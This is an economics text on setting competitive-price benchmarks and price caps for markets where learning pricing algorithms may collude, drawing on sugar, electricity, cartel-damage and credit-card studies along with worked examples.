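Genesove and Mullin's inferred cost for refined sugar was closest to the true cost when they estimated conduct along with it, and they concluded that the test largely validated the method. That estimate, $3.94, was off by 3%, which is very good for a study of the industry. The same error matters more in a benchmark. The average price was $4.03 and the true margin was only about 22 cents, but the estimate implied a margin of 9 cents. In a market for identical products with spare capacity, the Nash price equals marginal cost, so a cap at $3.94 would have left more than half of the overcharge in place.

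The monopoly assumption did so badly because the refiners had little market power. Their conduct parameter was about 0.10 measured directly and 0.04 measured indirectly. A regulator might have assumed something close to monopoly because the dominant company's market share averaged 63%. Genesove and Mullin think the threat of new refineries and of foreign imports held prices down.

A benchmark also has to keep up with costs. In 1897 the revolution in Cuba cut off the island's exports, and in the third quarter the price of raw sugar was 68 cents higher than a year before and the price of refined sugar was 70 cents higher. The perfect-competition model predicted a 69-cent rise in the refined price, and the monopoly model predicted 18 cents. A regulator who updated a cap with the monopoly model would have allowed refiners to pass on about a quarter of their extra cost. When Genesove and Mullin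 used the true conversion rate from raw to refined sugar in the monopoly model, its prediction improved to 37 cents, so one reliable fact about cost can improve even a badly wrong model.

The indirect method tracked changes in competition better than it measured the level. New refineries set off price wars twice in the period, and the estimated conduct parameter fell by 0.11 in those years, close to the fall of 0.13 calculated from the cost data. A regulator might therefore rely on such estimates more to detect changes in conduct than to set a cap.

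Genesove and Mullin point out that sugar was extraordinarily well suited to these techniques. One visible input made up over 90% of the cost, its price varied a lot, and there was little market power to mismeasure. Corts expected the problem he raised to be serious only where market power is high, so the sugar study is a weak test of his objection.

Outsiders can also measure marginal cost in electricity, because it depends mostly on fuel prices and on how efficiently each plant burns its fuel. In *Biases in Static Oligopoly Models*, Kim and Knittel (2006) compared directly measured marginal costs in the California market with the costs and markups that the indirect method produced, and found that the method estimated markups poorly. One likely reason it did worse than in sugar is that power companies turn to more expensive plants as demand grows. A rise in demand then raises marginal cost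 too, which makes it harder to tell how much of a price increase reflects market power.

British electricity shows a different kind of error. Two companies dominated generation in the 1990s, and customers hardly reduced their use when the price rose, so most economic models predicted prices far above marginal cost. In *Measuring Duopoly Power in the British Electricity Spot Market*, Wolfram (1999) estimated markups with direct cost measures and with several methods that use no cost data. All the estimates put prices above marginal cost, but far below what most of the models predicted. She suggested regulatory constraints, the threat of entry and financial contracts as possible explanations.

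Fixed-price contracts lower the Nash price. A generator that has already sold most of its output at a fixed price gains little from a high spot price, so it has less reason to push the spot price up. A model that leaves out the contracts therefore overestimates the Nash price, even if its demand and cost figures are perfect. A regulator who based a cap on that estimate would have set it far above the prices that firms were already charging.

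More detailed models can do better. Crawford and colleagues (2007) modeled the same market but included capacity limits and what it costs a generator to exploit them. Their model predicts markups of 22–23% in generators' offers at peak demand, very close to Wolfram's estimates. But a regulator setting a benchmark for a new market would have to decide which details matter without having such estimates to compare with.

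Courts face a similar task when they calculate cartel damages. They need the but-for price, which is what customers would have paid without the cartel, and economists have produced many hundreds of such estimates. Connor assembled a large collection of them, and an early survey of his put the average overcharge of successful cartels at about 50% of the but-for price. Boyer and Kotchoni (2015) reanalyzed the collection in *How Much Do Cartel Overcharge?* and arrived at about 16% after correcting for errors in the estimates and for publication bias. If the cartel price is 1.925, an overcharge of 50% implies a but-for price of 1.28, and one of 16% implies 1.66. Authorities had mostly already caught these cartels, and the estimates could often draw on prices from before or after the cartel. A regulator supervising pricing agents may have no such period for comparison.

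### What firms and regulators know

A firm knows far more about its own costs than an outsider who infers them from prices, but its accounts do not list marginal cost. Someone has to decide which expenses grow with output, and that choice can change the result. In the sugar study, government audits put refiners' costs other than raw sugar at 25 cents per hundred pounds if labor counted as a variable cost and 18 cents if it did not. Genesove and Mullin also calculated the conduct parameter with the lowest figure the evidence allowed, 16 cents instead of 26. This lowers marginal cost by less than 3% but raises measured market power by half, from 0.10 to 0.15.

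A firm with a pricing agent also has very good data on its own demand. Because the agent's exploratory prices are random, they are unrelated to how popular the product is that day, so the firm can compare sales at different prices directly, without an instrument. However, an hour-long experiment measures only how customers respond within an hour, which is the problem that led Genesove and Mullin to avoid weekly data. Also, once the agent has stopped exploring, its old experiments describe customers as they were during training.

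Even a firm that knows its own cost and demand perfectly cannot calculate the Nash price from them alone. Suppose its rival charges a collusive price of 1.925. The firm's experiments would show that its most profitable price is about 1.66 if the rival does not react, which is 0.19 above the Nash price of 1.473. To find the Nash price, the firm would have to work out what its rival would charge if it competed too, and that depends on the rival's cost. Competitors that exchanged their costs to calculate a benchmark would risk giving each other the information that a cartel needs.

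A regulator that can demand records can collect costs and sales from every firm and solve for all the prices together. This removes the circular step, since the cost figures no longer come from the prices under suspicion. The remaining errors are easier to bound. In the example market, a marginal cost that is 0.10 too high for both firms makes the benchmark 0.09 too high. If cost is correct but the analyst overestimates $\mu$ by 20%, so that customers seem less sensitive to price than they are, the benchmark is 1.546, or 0.07 too high. A better demand estimate therefore improves the benchmark when costs are measured.

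The regulator's figures also arrive late. Firms report costs by the month or quarter, while an agent can change its price every hour. NERA, an economic consultancy, raised this objection when the British energy regulator Ofgem wanted to judge generators' prices over periods as short as two weeks or a few hours. It argued that regulators cannot know for certain where the competitive price lies, and that if they could, there would be no need for competition. The first point is right for most products, but an inexact benchmark can still be useful if its error is small compared with the overcharge it is supposed to remove. In the example market, errors of 0.07 or 0.09 would still leave most of a 0.302 overcharge visible. An error of the same size would hide the overcharge of Frick's agents, who settled at the equivalent of about 1.56.

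Some of the information needed to estimate the benchmark is not in anyone's records. If every seller's agent learned to charge high prices from the start, neither the firms nor the regulator has seen how the market behaves when the sellers compete. Records of the agents' early random prices might help estimate demand, but a firm has no reason to keep them unless required to. The regulator also depends on the firms for most of its cost figures, and a firm has a reason to overstate its costs if it expects them to determine its price cap.

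## How firms and agents can shift the benchmark

Honest estimates of the competitive price can be too high or too low, but a firm that supplies the data has a reason to push the estimate up. In the example market, two firms with a marginal cost of 1 can raise the estimated Nash price from 1.473 to 1.650 by both reporting a cost of 1.2. The lie gains them nothing if they compete, because they would charge 1.473 anyway. Here it helps only firms that coordinate, which are the ones the cap is meant to restrain. With a hard cap of 1.650, each of them earns 0.289 per period instead of 0.223, or 30% more.

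### Reported costs

In *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, Baron and Myerson (1982) asked how to regulate a firm when only the firm knows its cost. The firm reports a cost, and the regulator uses the report to set a price and a subsidy. The best policy gives the firm no reason to lie, but the regulator has to give something up to achieve this.

To see why, suppose the example market has a single seller whose marginal cost is either 1 or 1.2, and the regulator sets the price equal to the reported cost. At a price of 1.2, 96% of customers buy. A seller with a cost of 1 can report 1.2 and earn 0.2 on each sale, or 0.192 in total, while an honest report would earn it nothing. To get an honest report, the regulator has to leave the low-cost seller a profit of at least 0.192. Economists call this profit an information rent.

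The regulator can reduce the rent by setting a higher price for sellers that report the high cost. Fewer customers buy at that price, so the lie pays less. If $\rho$ is the probability that cost is low and $w$ is the weight the regulator gives to profit relative to customers' gains, the best price after a high-cost report is

$$p_H=c_H+\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,(1-w)\,(c_H-c_L)$$

Suppose the low cost is three times as likely as the high one and the regulator gives profit no weight. The price is then 1.2 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.8. Only 69% of customers buy at 1.8, so the rent falls to 0.138. But customers of a seller whose cost really is 1.2 pay 0.6 above cost. The regulator accepts this markup to leave less profit to low-cost sellers.

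A regulator of pricing agents would rarely have subsidies to give, but it could ignore reports and choose one benchmark for the whole range of likely costs. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, give conditions under which a price cap is then the best policy, and show that excluding high-cost firms from the market can be optimal. Wei and Zou (2025), in *Regulating a Monopolist without Subsidy*, allow the regulator to tax high prices but not to subsidize low ones. Under certain conditions, the best policy is to tax only prices above a benchmark, at a rising rate. A low-cost firm's reward is then the freedom to set its own price below the benchmark. They also find that not intervening at all is best in some markets, and that this is more likely when customers respond little to price and high costs are common.

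Firms cannot change a benchmark of this kind through what they report, but it will be wrong for most of them. If the regulator sets it for firms with a cost of 1.2, two colluding firms with a cost of 1 can charge 1.650, just as they could if they had lied about their cost.

Audits make it harder for firms to lie about their costs, and a regulator can concentrate them on firms that report high costs, but audits do not stop real costs from rising. When both firms' costs rise by 0.2, the Nash price rises by 0.177, so firms held to a benchmark that follows their audited costs can recover most of the cost of any waste from customers. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), a review of the economist's work, older forms of regulation that compensated firms for their costs had this fault, and regulators increasingly replaced them with price caps. Telephone companies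 under caps charged less on average and reported higher profits than those under cost-based rules. The review warns that efficient companies may have been more likely to choose caps, which would explain part of the difference.

The most useful safeguard is an outside cost index, a published price that the firm can't easily influence. The published price of raw sugar would have worked well for the refiners that Genesove and Mullin studied. A refiner that exaggerated its other costs, which were 26 cents, by a tenth would have raised its estimated marginal cost of $3.81 by less than 3 cents. Few products depend so heavily on one input. The index also misses real changes in the firms' other costs. If those rise by 0.10, the benchmark in the example market ends up about 0.09 too low.

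### Today's price and tomorrow's benchmark

A firm's behavior can also reveal its costs, and the firm may change its behavior to hide them. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, model a planner who sets a firm's terms in each of two periods and cannot commit to the second period's terms in advance. Only the firm knows whether its productivity is high or low. If it produces a lot in the first period, the planner learns that its productivity is high and sets terms that take away all its profit in the second.

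A productive firm therefore weighs the profit it loses now by producing as little as an unproductive firm against the discounted profit it keeps later if the planner stays uncertain. It hides its productivity when the loss is relatively small, reveals it when the loss is relatively large, and does each with some probability in between. This is the ratchet effect, and Freixas and colleagues point out that it also applies to an efficient regulated firm whose price the regulator keeps revising downward. In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, Laffont and Tirole (1985) found in a related model that no first-period terms would make every type of firm reveal itself.

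A moving average of the firm's own past prices is a simple rule with the same problem. Suppose the benchmark is the average of an agent's last four prices:

$$b_t=\frac{p_{t-1}+p_{t-2}+p_{t-3}+p_{t-4}}{4}$$

The agent has the rule in advance, so it can account for the rule when it sets prices. Some electricity markets use a similar rule, basing reference levels on a generator's own earlier offers.

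To simplify the arithmetic, suppose two colluding agents always charge the same price, have charged 1.775 for a long time, and face a hard cap at the benchmark. Demand then weakens for one period because the appeal of buying nothing, $a_0$, rises from 0 to 0.5. The most profitable joint price in that period is 1.59. The table shows what each agent earns if both stay at 1.775 and what each earns if both cut to 1.59 and afterwards charge as much as the cap allows.

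| Period | Cap after a cut | Price after a cut | Profit with the cut | Profit without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weak demand) | 1.775 | 1.590 | 0.172 | 0.155 |
| 2 | 1.729 | 1.729 | 0.312 | 0.322 |
| 3 | 1.717 | 1.717 | 0.309 | 0.322 |
| 4 | 1.703 | 1.703 | 0.305 | 0.322 |
| 5 | 1.685 | 1.685 | 0.300 | 0.322 |
| 6 | 1.708 | 1.708 | 0.306 | 0.322 |
| Long run | 1.701 | 1.701 | 0.304 | 0.322 |

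The cut earns each agent an extra 0.017 in the first period, but by the end of the third period each has lost more than that to the tighter cap. The cap never returns to 1.775, because each new price is limited by an average that already includes the cut. With four prices in the average, 40% of a single cut becomes permanent. At a discount factor of 0.95, the later losses add up to about 19 times the gain, so far-sighted agents keep their price at 1.775 and customers miss a price cut they would otherwise have had. The cut is profitable only for agents with a discount factor below about 0.56.

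An older proposal for regulating monopolies depends on this kind of short-sightedness. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Vogelsang and Finsinger suggested in 1979 that a regulator could limit a firm's average price using its previous prices and observed cost, without knowing its cost or demand functions. Prices would gradually approach the least harmful levels at which the firm breaks even, but only if the firm ignored future periods. The Academy calls this a very strong assumption.

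The rule also harms firms that price competitively. Suppose two firms charge 1.473, and a cheap delivery lowers their marginal cost to 0.8 for one period. They pass on the saving by charging 1.286, and their cap then settles at 1.398, which is 0.075 too low. If their costs later rise, the cap can't rise with them.

If a reward penalty replaces the cap, the agents can raise the benchmark by accepting penalties for a few periods. Suppose both raise their price from 1.473 to 1.775 and the penalty rate is 1, so the penalty takes away the whole overcharge. The benchmark rises by 0.0755 each period until it reaches 1.775 in the fifth. Each agent's reward over those five periods is 0.197, 0.228, 0.259, 0.291 and 0.322, compared with 0.223 per period at the old price. By the third period, each agent's total reward is higher than it would have been at the old price, and from the fifth period on the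 agents incur no penalty.

A delay between a price and its effect on the benchmark weakens both incentives. If the average leaves out the 22 most recent prices, the one-period cut in the table becomes worthwhile. The delay must be 28 periods to make the jump to 1.775 unprofitable. At a penalty rate of 0.5, no delay is long enough to do so, because the agents earn more than before even under the full penalty.

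For an agent that sets prices hourly with a discount factor of 0.95, 28 periods are little more than a day. But a firm that cares about next year's profit has good reason to give its agent a higher discount factor. If 0.95 applies to a year instead of an hour, a comparable delay lasts about 28 years. During that delay, the benchmark doesn't reflect any changes in cost, though a regulator could remove part of this error by adjusting the old prices with an outside cost index.

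Delay works only if the firm believes the regulator will keep to it. Freixas and colleagues observe that a planner always prefers to commit to a rule if it can, but that its successor may not feel bound by the promise. The Academy similarly notes that a firm may not invest in lowering its costs if it expects a tighter cap afterwards.

### Benchmarks taken from similar firms

If a firm can shift its benchmark through its own data, the regulator can leave those data out. Shleifer (1985) proposed in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* that the price a regulated firm receives should depend on the costs of identical firms. Suppose three firms, each the only seller in its town, have marginal costs of 1.00, 1.10 and 1.20. If each firm's benchmark is the average of the other two firms' marginal costs, the benchmarks are 1.15, 1.10 and 1.05.

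If the first firm falsely reports 1.20, its own benchmark stays at 1.15 and only the other two firms' benchmarks rise. If it actually lowers its cost by 0.10, its benchmark still doesn't change, so it keeps the whole saving. Shleifer shows that in equilibrium each firm then makes the socially efficient effort to reduce its costs. He compares the scheme to Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people, which pays hospitals a set amount for each patient in a given diagnostic group.

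Under a yardstick, a firm cannot shift its own benchmark alone, but the firms can still shift it together. If all three firms exaggerate their costs by 0.20, every benchmark rises by 0.20. An agreement to do this is harder to organize in a larger group, but pricing agents might not need one. Suppose each town has two sellers that use the same kind of learning agent, and each pair independently settles at a price of 1.775. A yardstick based on prices in the other towns would also be 1.775, even though agents in different towns had never interacted.

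Competition between the firms in the yardstick can also give them a reason to exaggerate their costs. In Shleifer's scheme each firm is a franchised monopoly, so it gains nothing from a higher benchmark for another firm. In the example market, a firm that charges 1.473 earns 0.223 if its rival charges the same and 0.293 if the rival charges 1.650. Exaggerating its costs can therefore raise a firm's profit by loosening its rival's cap, even if its own cap stays the same. With only two sellers, leaving out a firm's own data also makes its benchmark depend entirely on its rival's data.

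Firms in separate markets, preferably with different pricing software, are a safer but less accurate comparison. If the regulator applies the competitive price from a town with three sellers to a town with two, the benchmark is 1.370 when it should be 1.473. Shleifer's scheme can adjust for differences that the regulator observes, such as the number of sellers, but any unobserved difference becomes part of the benchmark error.

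### Would a learning agent find these strategies?

A brief search found no 2025 or 2026 study of learning agents held to a benchmark based on their own past prices or those of similar firms. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit of pricing algorithms that would also rely on sellers' data. A regulator would apply a statistical test to data the algorithms collect, to check whether their prices were close to the best response to market conditions.

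Financial markets offer a loose comparison. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) simulated a market where some sequences of trades are profitable only because the trader's own orders move the price. They trained a learning agent on simulated data and compared it with a method that first used the same amount of data to estimate how orders move prices. The learning agent did better when those estimates suffered from sampling error, and the other method did better when prices fluctuated little. When prices fluctuated a lot, neither found a way to manipulate them. A noisy market might also hide the link between an agent's price and its later benchmark, but the simulation did not include a benchmark rule.

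Agents like those of Calvano and colleagues would face a more basic obstacle because they observe only the last period's prices. The average of four grid prices can take 57 values, so an agent that also tracked its benchmark would need a table 57 times as large, and the original table was already slow to learn. Frick's neural networks need no table and might handle the extra information more easily.

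With a hard cap at the moving average, the agent's random exploration would cause problems much sooner. Every random price below the cap lowers the average, and the cap stops the agent from offsetting it with a higher price later. An agent that started by choosing randomly among the permitted prices would push its cap down to the lowest price on the grid within a few dozen periods. The regulator would have to exclude exploratory prices from the average and rely on the firm to identify them.

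## Hard price caps

A programmer can impose a hard cap on a pricing agent either by deleting the prices above the benchmark or by letting the agent pick them and charging the cap instead. Both methods keep the price at or below the cap, but they affect the agent's learning differently.

### Deleting prices or clipping them

Deleting prices shrinks the agent's table. In the example market, a cap of 1.563, which is 0.09 above the Nash price, leaves four of the 15 grid prices, from 1.428 to 1.544. If the cap applies to both agents, only 16 pairs of past prices can occur, so the table has 64 cells instead of 3,375. Q-learning updates one cell at a time, and Calvano and colleagues explain that it takes more periods to learn when there are more states or prices. While both agents choose at random, Q-learning updates each cell about once every 64 periods under the cap and once every 3,375 without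 it. A capped agent should therefore settle much sooner.

The change is less smooth for an agent that has already learned high prices. Two agents that charge 1.775 forever earn 0.322 each per period, which is worth 6.44 at a discount factor of 0.95. If both charge the highest remaining price, they earn 0.252 each, worth 5.03. The agent learned its estimates for the permitted prices when prices always returned to a high level, so those estimates are now too high. At a learning rate of 0.15, if the agent keeps charging one price, each update removes only 0.75% of the excess in that price's estimate, and halving the excess takes about 92 updates. As that estimate falls, another price's estimate becomes the highest, and the agent switches to that price. Prices may therefore keep changing for a while even if the agent no longer picks any at random.

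If the maximum in the update still included the forbidden prices, the agent would keep computing new estimates from its old estimates for those prices, which it can no longer correct.

Clipping lets the agent pick any price but limits what the firm charges to the cap. If the agent picks 1.775 and the cap is 1.563, customers pay 1.563. Eleven of the 15 grid prices then lead to the same charge, so an agent that picks at random charges the cap 73% of the time. If the prices above the cap were deleted instead, it would charge the highest remaining price only 25% of the time. Under clipping, each agent therefore mostly faces a rival charging the cap early in learning. Against such a rival, its profit varies only from 0.254 to 0.262 across the five prices it can charge. Random changes in the rival's price move that profit by 0.05 or more, so the agent needs many periods to learn which of its prices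 is best.

Agents that can choose any price in a range, like Frick's, have no columns to delete, so clipping is the obvious method for them. But clipping can leave them stuck at the cap. The network that chooses the price shifts its choice in the direction that raises the other network's profit estimate. Any choice above the cap results in the agent charging the cap, so all such choices bring the same profit and the estimate gives no direction. An agent whose choices have drifted up to 1.8 may therefore keep charging the cap even if 1.51 would earn more. A regulator who saw this might mistake it for collusion. The programmer can avoid the problem by rescaling the agent's output so that its highest choice equals the cap.

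The usual simulations already cap prices in effect, because their price grid stops slightly above the monopoly price. In an early version of their paper, Calvano and colleagues also tried wider grids, including some that reached down to marginal cost. This made no real difference, because the agents' prices generally stayed between the Nash and monopoly prices. We can learn little from a ceiling above the monopoly price about the effects of one low enough to force prices down.

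A search found no simulations that hold learning agents to a binding cap. Such a simulation would need to give agents the same number of possible prices with and without the cap, because that number itself affects the results. Calvano and colleagues report that Klein's 2018 study found that agents with six possible prices earned about half of the extra profit from collusion, and that agents with 12 or 100 earned more. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found much lower prices with a grid of 200. Cutting the grid from 15 prices to four to impose the cap would mix this effect with that of the cap, so it would be better to fit 15 prices into the permitted range.

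Without such simulations, the effects of a cap have to come from calculation and from evidence about human sellers. In the example market they depend mainly on where the cap lies relative to the Nash price of 1.473 and the marginal cost of 1:

| Cap | Price if firms compete | Price under full collusion | Profit per firm if they compete | Profit per firm under full collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
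| None | 1.473 | 1.925 | 0.223 | 0.338 |
| 1.700 | 1.473 | 1.700 | 0.223 | 0.304 |
| 1.563 | 1.473 | 1.563 | 0.223 | 0.259 |
| 1.300 | 1.300 | 1.300 | 0.146 | 0.146 |
| 1.100 | 1.100 | 1.100 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.950 | −0.025 | −0.025 |

The last row assumes that the firms have to keep selling, which real firms usually don't.

### Caps above the Nash price

A cap above the Nash price makes colluding firms lower their price to the cap but does not affect competing firms, which already charge less. At a cap of 1.563, a cartel's price falls by 0.362 and the share of customers who buy rises from 73% to 92%. Each firm still earns 0.563 on every unit, more than the competitive margin of 0.473, so the cap gives no firm a reason to leave.

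The firms can go on colluding at the cap, though, and in one respect that is easier than colluding at the monopoly price. Economists usually study this with a strategy called grim trigger. Both firms charge the agreed price until one of them undercuts it, and from then on both charge the Nash price forever. Let $\pi^C$ be a firm's profit per period while both keep to the agreed price, $\pi^D$ its profit in the period when it undercuts, and $\pi^N$ its profit at the Nash price. Keeping to the agreement pays if

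$$\frac{\pi^C}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;\pi^D+\frac{\delta\,\pi^N}{1-\delta}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \delta\;\ge\;\frac{\pi^D-\pi^C}{\pi^D-\pi^N}$$

At the monopoly price of 1.925, each firm earns 0.3375. The best undercutting price is 1.662, which earns 0.4117 for one period, and the Nash profit is 0.2229. To sustain the monopoly price, the discount factor must therefore be at least (0.4117 − 0.3375)/(0.4117 − 0.2229), or 0.39. The table repeats the calculation for lower prices.

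| Agreed price | One-period gain from undercutting | Loss in each later period | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.925 | 0.0742 | 0.1146 | 0.39 |
| 1.775 | 0.0312 | 0.0991 | 0.24 |
| 1.700 | 0.0172 | 0.0813 | 0.17 |
| 1.563 | 0.0026 | 0.0360 | 0.07 |

At an agreed price of 1.563, even a firm that gives next period's profit a tenth of the weight of today's would keep to the agreement. A firm at the Nash price is already charging its best price against its rival, and small price changes near that maximum make almost no difference to its profit. As the agreed price approaches the Nash price, the gain from undercutting therefore shrinks roughly with the square of the distance between them, while the extra profit from collusion shrinks only in proportion to that distance. Near the Nash price, a firm would gain very little from undercutting compared with the collusive profit it would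 lose.

The pattern is the same with milder punishments. The trained Q-learning agent in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) charges a competitive price for one period after a rival undercuts it, then returns to the monopoly price if the rival has also charged the competitive price. With a one-period punishment in the example market, the discount factor needed is 0.65 at the monopoly price and again only 0.07 at a price of 1.563.

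The result depends on the products being different. If they were identical and firms could undercut by a tiny amount, the undercutter would take all the customers and double its profit, so the discount factor needed would be 0.5 at any agreed price above cost. In Normann and colleagues' market the products are identical but prices are whole numbers from 0 to 5, and grim trigger needs a discount factor of 1/3 at a price of 4 and 1/4 at a price of 3. The requirement is lower at 3 because the price grid is coarse, so a firm must give up a third of its price to undercut, compared with a quarter at 4.

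Two firms that can sustain a price of 1.563 under the cap could also have sustained it without the cap, so the cap does not make collusion possible. The best undercutting price against a rival at 1.563 is 1.512, and the punishment price is 1.473. Both are below the cap, so the cap changes none of the three profits in the condition. Without the cap, patient firms had no reason to agree on 1.563 because they could sustain higher prices. At the usual discount factor of 0.95, they could sustain any price in the table.

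The condition is also a poor guide to the prices learning agents reach. With a discount factor of 0.35, grim trigger could sustain prices up to about 1.88, but Calvano and colleagues' agents reached a profit gain of only 16% at that setting, which corresponds to a steady price of about 1.52.

The cap itself gives sellers a price they all know. Without it, firms that want to coordinate without talking have to settle on one of many possible prices. Thirteen of the 15 prices on the full grid are above the Nash price, compared with only two of the four left under the cap. A price that stands out, as the cap does, so that each firm expects the others to choose it, is called a focal point.

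### Do sellers gather at a ceiling?

The best-known evidence that price caps can become focal points for tacit collusion comes from American credit cards in the 1980s, when many states limited the interest rate that issuers could charge. Knittel and Stango (2003), in *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion*, asked whether issuers coordinated on these ceilings without an agreement. The working-paper version reports that most issuers in the sample faced a state ceiling and that well over half of those charged exactly the maximum.

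That alone proves little, since a firm may charge the maximum only because the cap stops it from charging more. If marginal cost in the example market rose to 1.2, the Nash price would be 1.650, and two competing firms under a cap of 1.563 would both charge 1.563. Knittel and Stango therefore built a statistical model that separates issuers held down by the ceiling from issuers that would have charged less in a competitive market. They found that a statistically significant share of issuers matched a ceiling that did not bind them, and that this was common early in the decade but became harder to sustain by the end, as state markets merged into a national one.

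The pattern across states fits the theory fairly well. Tacit collusion was less likely where the ceiling was higher, consistent with undercutting being more profitable further from the competitive price. It was more likely where a few issuers dominated or costs were high, and less likely in periods of high demand, when a firm that undercuts has more customers to win. But the conclusion depends on the model's estimate of what each issuer would have charged without the ceiling, and making that estimate is much like estimating a benchmark.

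Two other field studies avoid some of this difficulty by using cases where the rules changed or differed between places. ZEW's *The Impact of Maximum Markup Regulation on Prices* examines the repeal of limits on wholesale and retail markups for nearly all fresh fruit and vegetables, using five products that had never been under the limits as a comparison. Wholesale and retail prices fell significantly after the repeal, which is hard to explain if the limits had been holding prices down. The study suggests that wholesalers had used the maximum markup to coordinate.

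The blog post *When Price Ceilings Become Price Targets* describes a study of weekly petrol prices in eight eastern Canadian cities between 1999 and 2007. The study compared Atlantic provinces that introduced price ceilings with cities in Ontario and Quebec, and found a statistically significant link between the ceilings and higher prices. The researchers could not confirm collusion because they had no data on individual firms.

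Laboratory experiments point the other way. Their large advantage is that the experimenter sets costs and demand and therefore knows the Nash price exactly. In *Price ceilings as focal points?*, Engelmann and Normann (2009) found lower prices in laboratory markets with a ceiling than in those without one, and the one-shot Nash equilibrium predicted prices accurately.

The earlier laboratory markets may have been too competitive for any focal point to matter. Engelmann and Müller (2011), in *Collusion through price ceilings?*, therefore designed a market to make a focal effect as likely as possible, but still found none. Collusion was as unlikely with a ceiling as without one, and the Nash equilibrium again predicted prices fairly well. They argue that the field studies might need to be re-examined.

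The experiments are stronger evidence about cause, but their subjects barely colluded. Calvano and colleagues note that in such experiments two people who can't communicate sometimes reach prices slightly above the Nash level, while three usually end up close to it. A ceiling can't do much to coordinate sellers who don't keep prices up. Credit card issuers dealt with the same competitors for years, which gave them far more opportunity to settle into a pricing pattern.

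Pricing agents don't fit either case well. Two of them often reach high prices without a ceiling, so they may not need a focal point. A Q-learning agent also has no way to represent that a number is prominent, or that its rival faces the same published number. The nearest equivalent to a focal point would be the mechanical effect of clipping, which makes both agents charge the cap in most of their early periods and so gives them much more experience of that price than of any other. It is an open question whether they would then stay at the cap, but a fairly simple simulation could answer it.

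The cap limits the damage that a focal effect can do. If two firms would have competed at 1.473, a cap of 1.563 can raise their price by at most 0.09. The same cap saves customers at least 0.212 per unit if two agents would otherwise have settled at 1.775. A looser cap of 1.80 would have no effect on agents that settle at 1.775, but it could raise the price of competing firms by as much as 0.327.

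### Caps below the Nash price

When the cap is between marginal cost and the Nash price, firms charge the same price whether or not they collude. Suppose the cap is 1.3 and one firm charges it. Its rival's best price would be 1.405, which the cap forbids, so the rival charges 1.3 too. A cartel would also charge 1.3. The highest permitted price is the most profitable one whatever the rival does, which makes it easy to learn, even for a short-sighted agent.

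In the short run, customers benefit because they pay the cap of 1.3 instead of the Nash price of 1.473, and the share who buy rises from 94% to 97%. But each firm's margin falls from 0.473 to 0.3, and its profit from 0.223 to 0.146. If each firm also has a fixed cost of 0.15 per period, it can cover that cost at the Nash price but not at the cap, and one of the two will eventually leave. The other then earns 0.283 before fixed costs, since it serves almost everyone.

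Customers of the remaining firm still pay only 1.3, but they have lost one of their two products. The standard measure of customers' gains under logit demand, which accounts for both price and choice, is 0.715 per period with two uncapped sellers, 0.881 with two sellers at a price of 1.3, and 0.715 with one seller at 1.3. Losing one firm therefore cancels the whole benefit of the cap. A looser cap of 1.4 would have left each firm a profit of 0.191 per period, enough for both to stay.

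Reynolds and Rietzke (2015), in *Price Caps, Oligopoly, and Entry*, study the same problem for firms that sell identical products and choose how much to make. Each firm pays a fixed cost to enter and does so only if it expects to recover that cost. If marginal cost is constant, a lower cap may attract fewer firms, but total output does not fall, because the firms that do enter produce more. Society also saves the entry costs of the firms that stay out. The best cap in their model is the lowest one at which a single firm is still willing to enter. That conclusion makes sense only when the firms' products are perfect substitutes.

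A price cap can also fail when marginal cost rises with output. In one of Reynolds and Rietzke's examples, two firms enter without a cap, each makes 3 units, and the price is 4. Each earns 7.5, which just covers the cost of entry. With a cap slightly below 4, two firms could not both recover that cost, so only one enters. At a cap of 3.9, that firm makes 3.9 units, because making more would cost it over 3.9 per extra unit. Customers want 6.3 units at that price but get 3.9, down from 6 without the cap. The cap therefore lowers the price by 2.5% and supply by 35%. Reynolds and Rietzke conclude that caps are less likely to help in industries where marginal cost rises steeply, and more likely to help where firms can easily change their size.

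If a cap is below marginal cost, a firm loses money on every unit it sells. With a cap of 0.95, each firm in the example market would lose 0.025 per period and would lose less by closing. An agent in the standard simulation can't close, because every price on its grid leads to some sales. It would learn to charge the cap, where its loss per period is smallest. A simulation of strict caps therefore has to let the agent stop selling, or it will show low prices and high sales in a market that would have no supply.

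A regulator is unlikely to set a cap below marginal cost on purpose, but costs can rise above a cap that was reasonable at first. In 1897, raw sugar prices rose by about three times the refiners' average margin, so a cap fixed at the refiners' price from the previous year would have been well below their marginal cost.

### When firms commit to supply before they know demand

In the example market, firms know demand and can serve any number of customers at the same cost per customer. Many real firms, though, must decide how much to produce before they know demand. Earle, Schmedders and Tatur (2006), in *On Price Caps Under Uncertainty*, show that this uncertainty can reverse the usual effect of a cap. In their model, firms choose a quantity, then learn demand, and sell at the market-clearing price or at the cap if that is lower.

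If demand is certain, lowering the cap toward marginal cost raises output. A firm with market power normally limits output because each extra unit lowers the price of all the others. When the cap sets the price, an extra unit does not lower it, so the firm expands. If demand is uncertain, the cap sets the price only when demand is strong. When demand is weak, extra units still push the price down, possibly below cost.

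Earle and colleagues give an example with a single firm and a marginal cost of 10. The highest price any customer would pay varies between 10 and 20, with values near 15 the most likely, and each unit produced lowers the market price by 1. At a cap of 10.3, the firm produces 2.018 units. At that output, demand is strong enough for the cap to apply 89% of the time, and an extra unit then adds 0.3 to profit. In the other 11% of cases, an extra unit reduces profit, and these gains and losses balance on average.

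Now the regulator lowers the cap to 10.2. An extra unit earns only 0.2 when demand is strong, which reduces its expected profit by 0.089. The cap also applies in 90% of cases instead of 89%, which adds back 0.018. The last units are no longer worth making, so the firm cuts its output to 1.809.

Solving the example for other caps shows how far the effect reaches:

| Cap | Output |
|---|---|
| None (average price 12.5) | 2.50 |
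| 12.0 | 2.78 |
| 11.0 | 2.62 |
| 10.3 | 2.02 |
| 10.2 | 1.81 |

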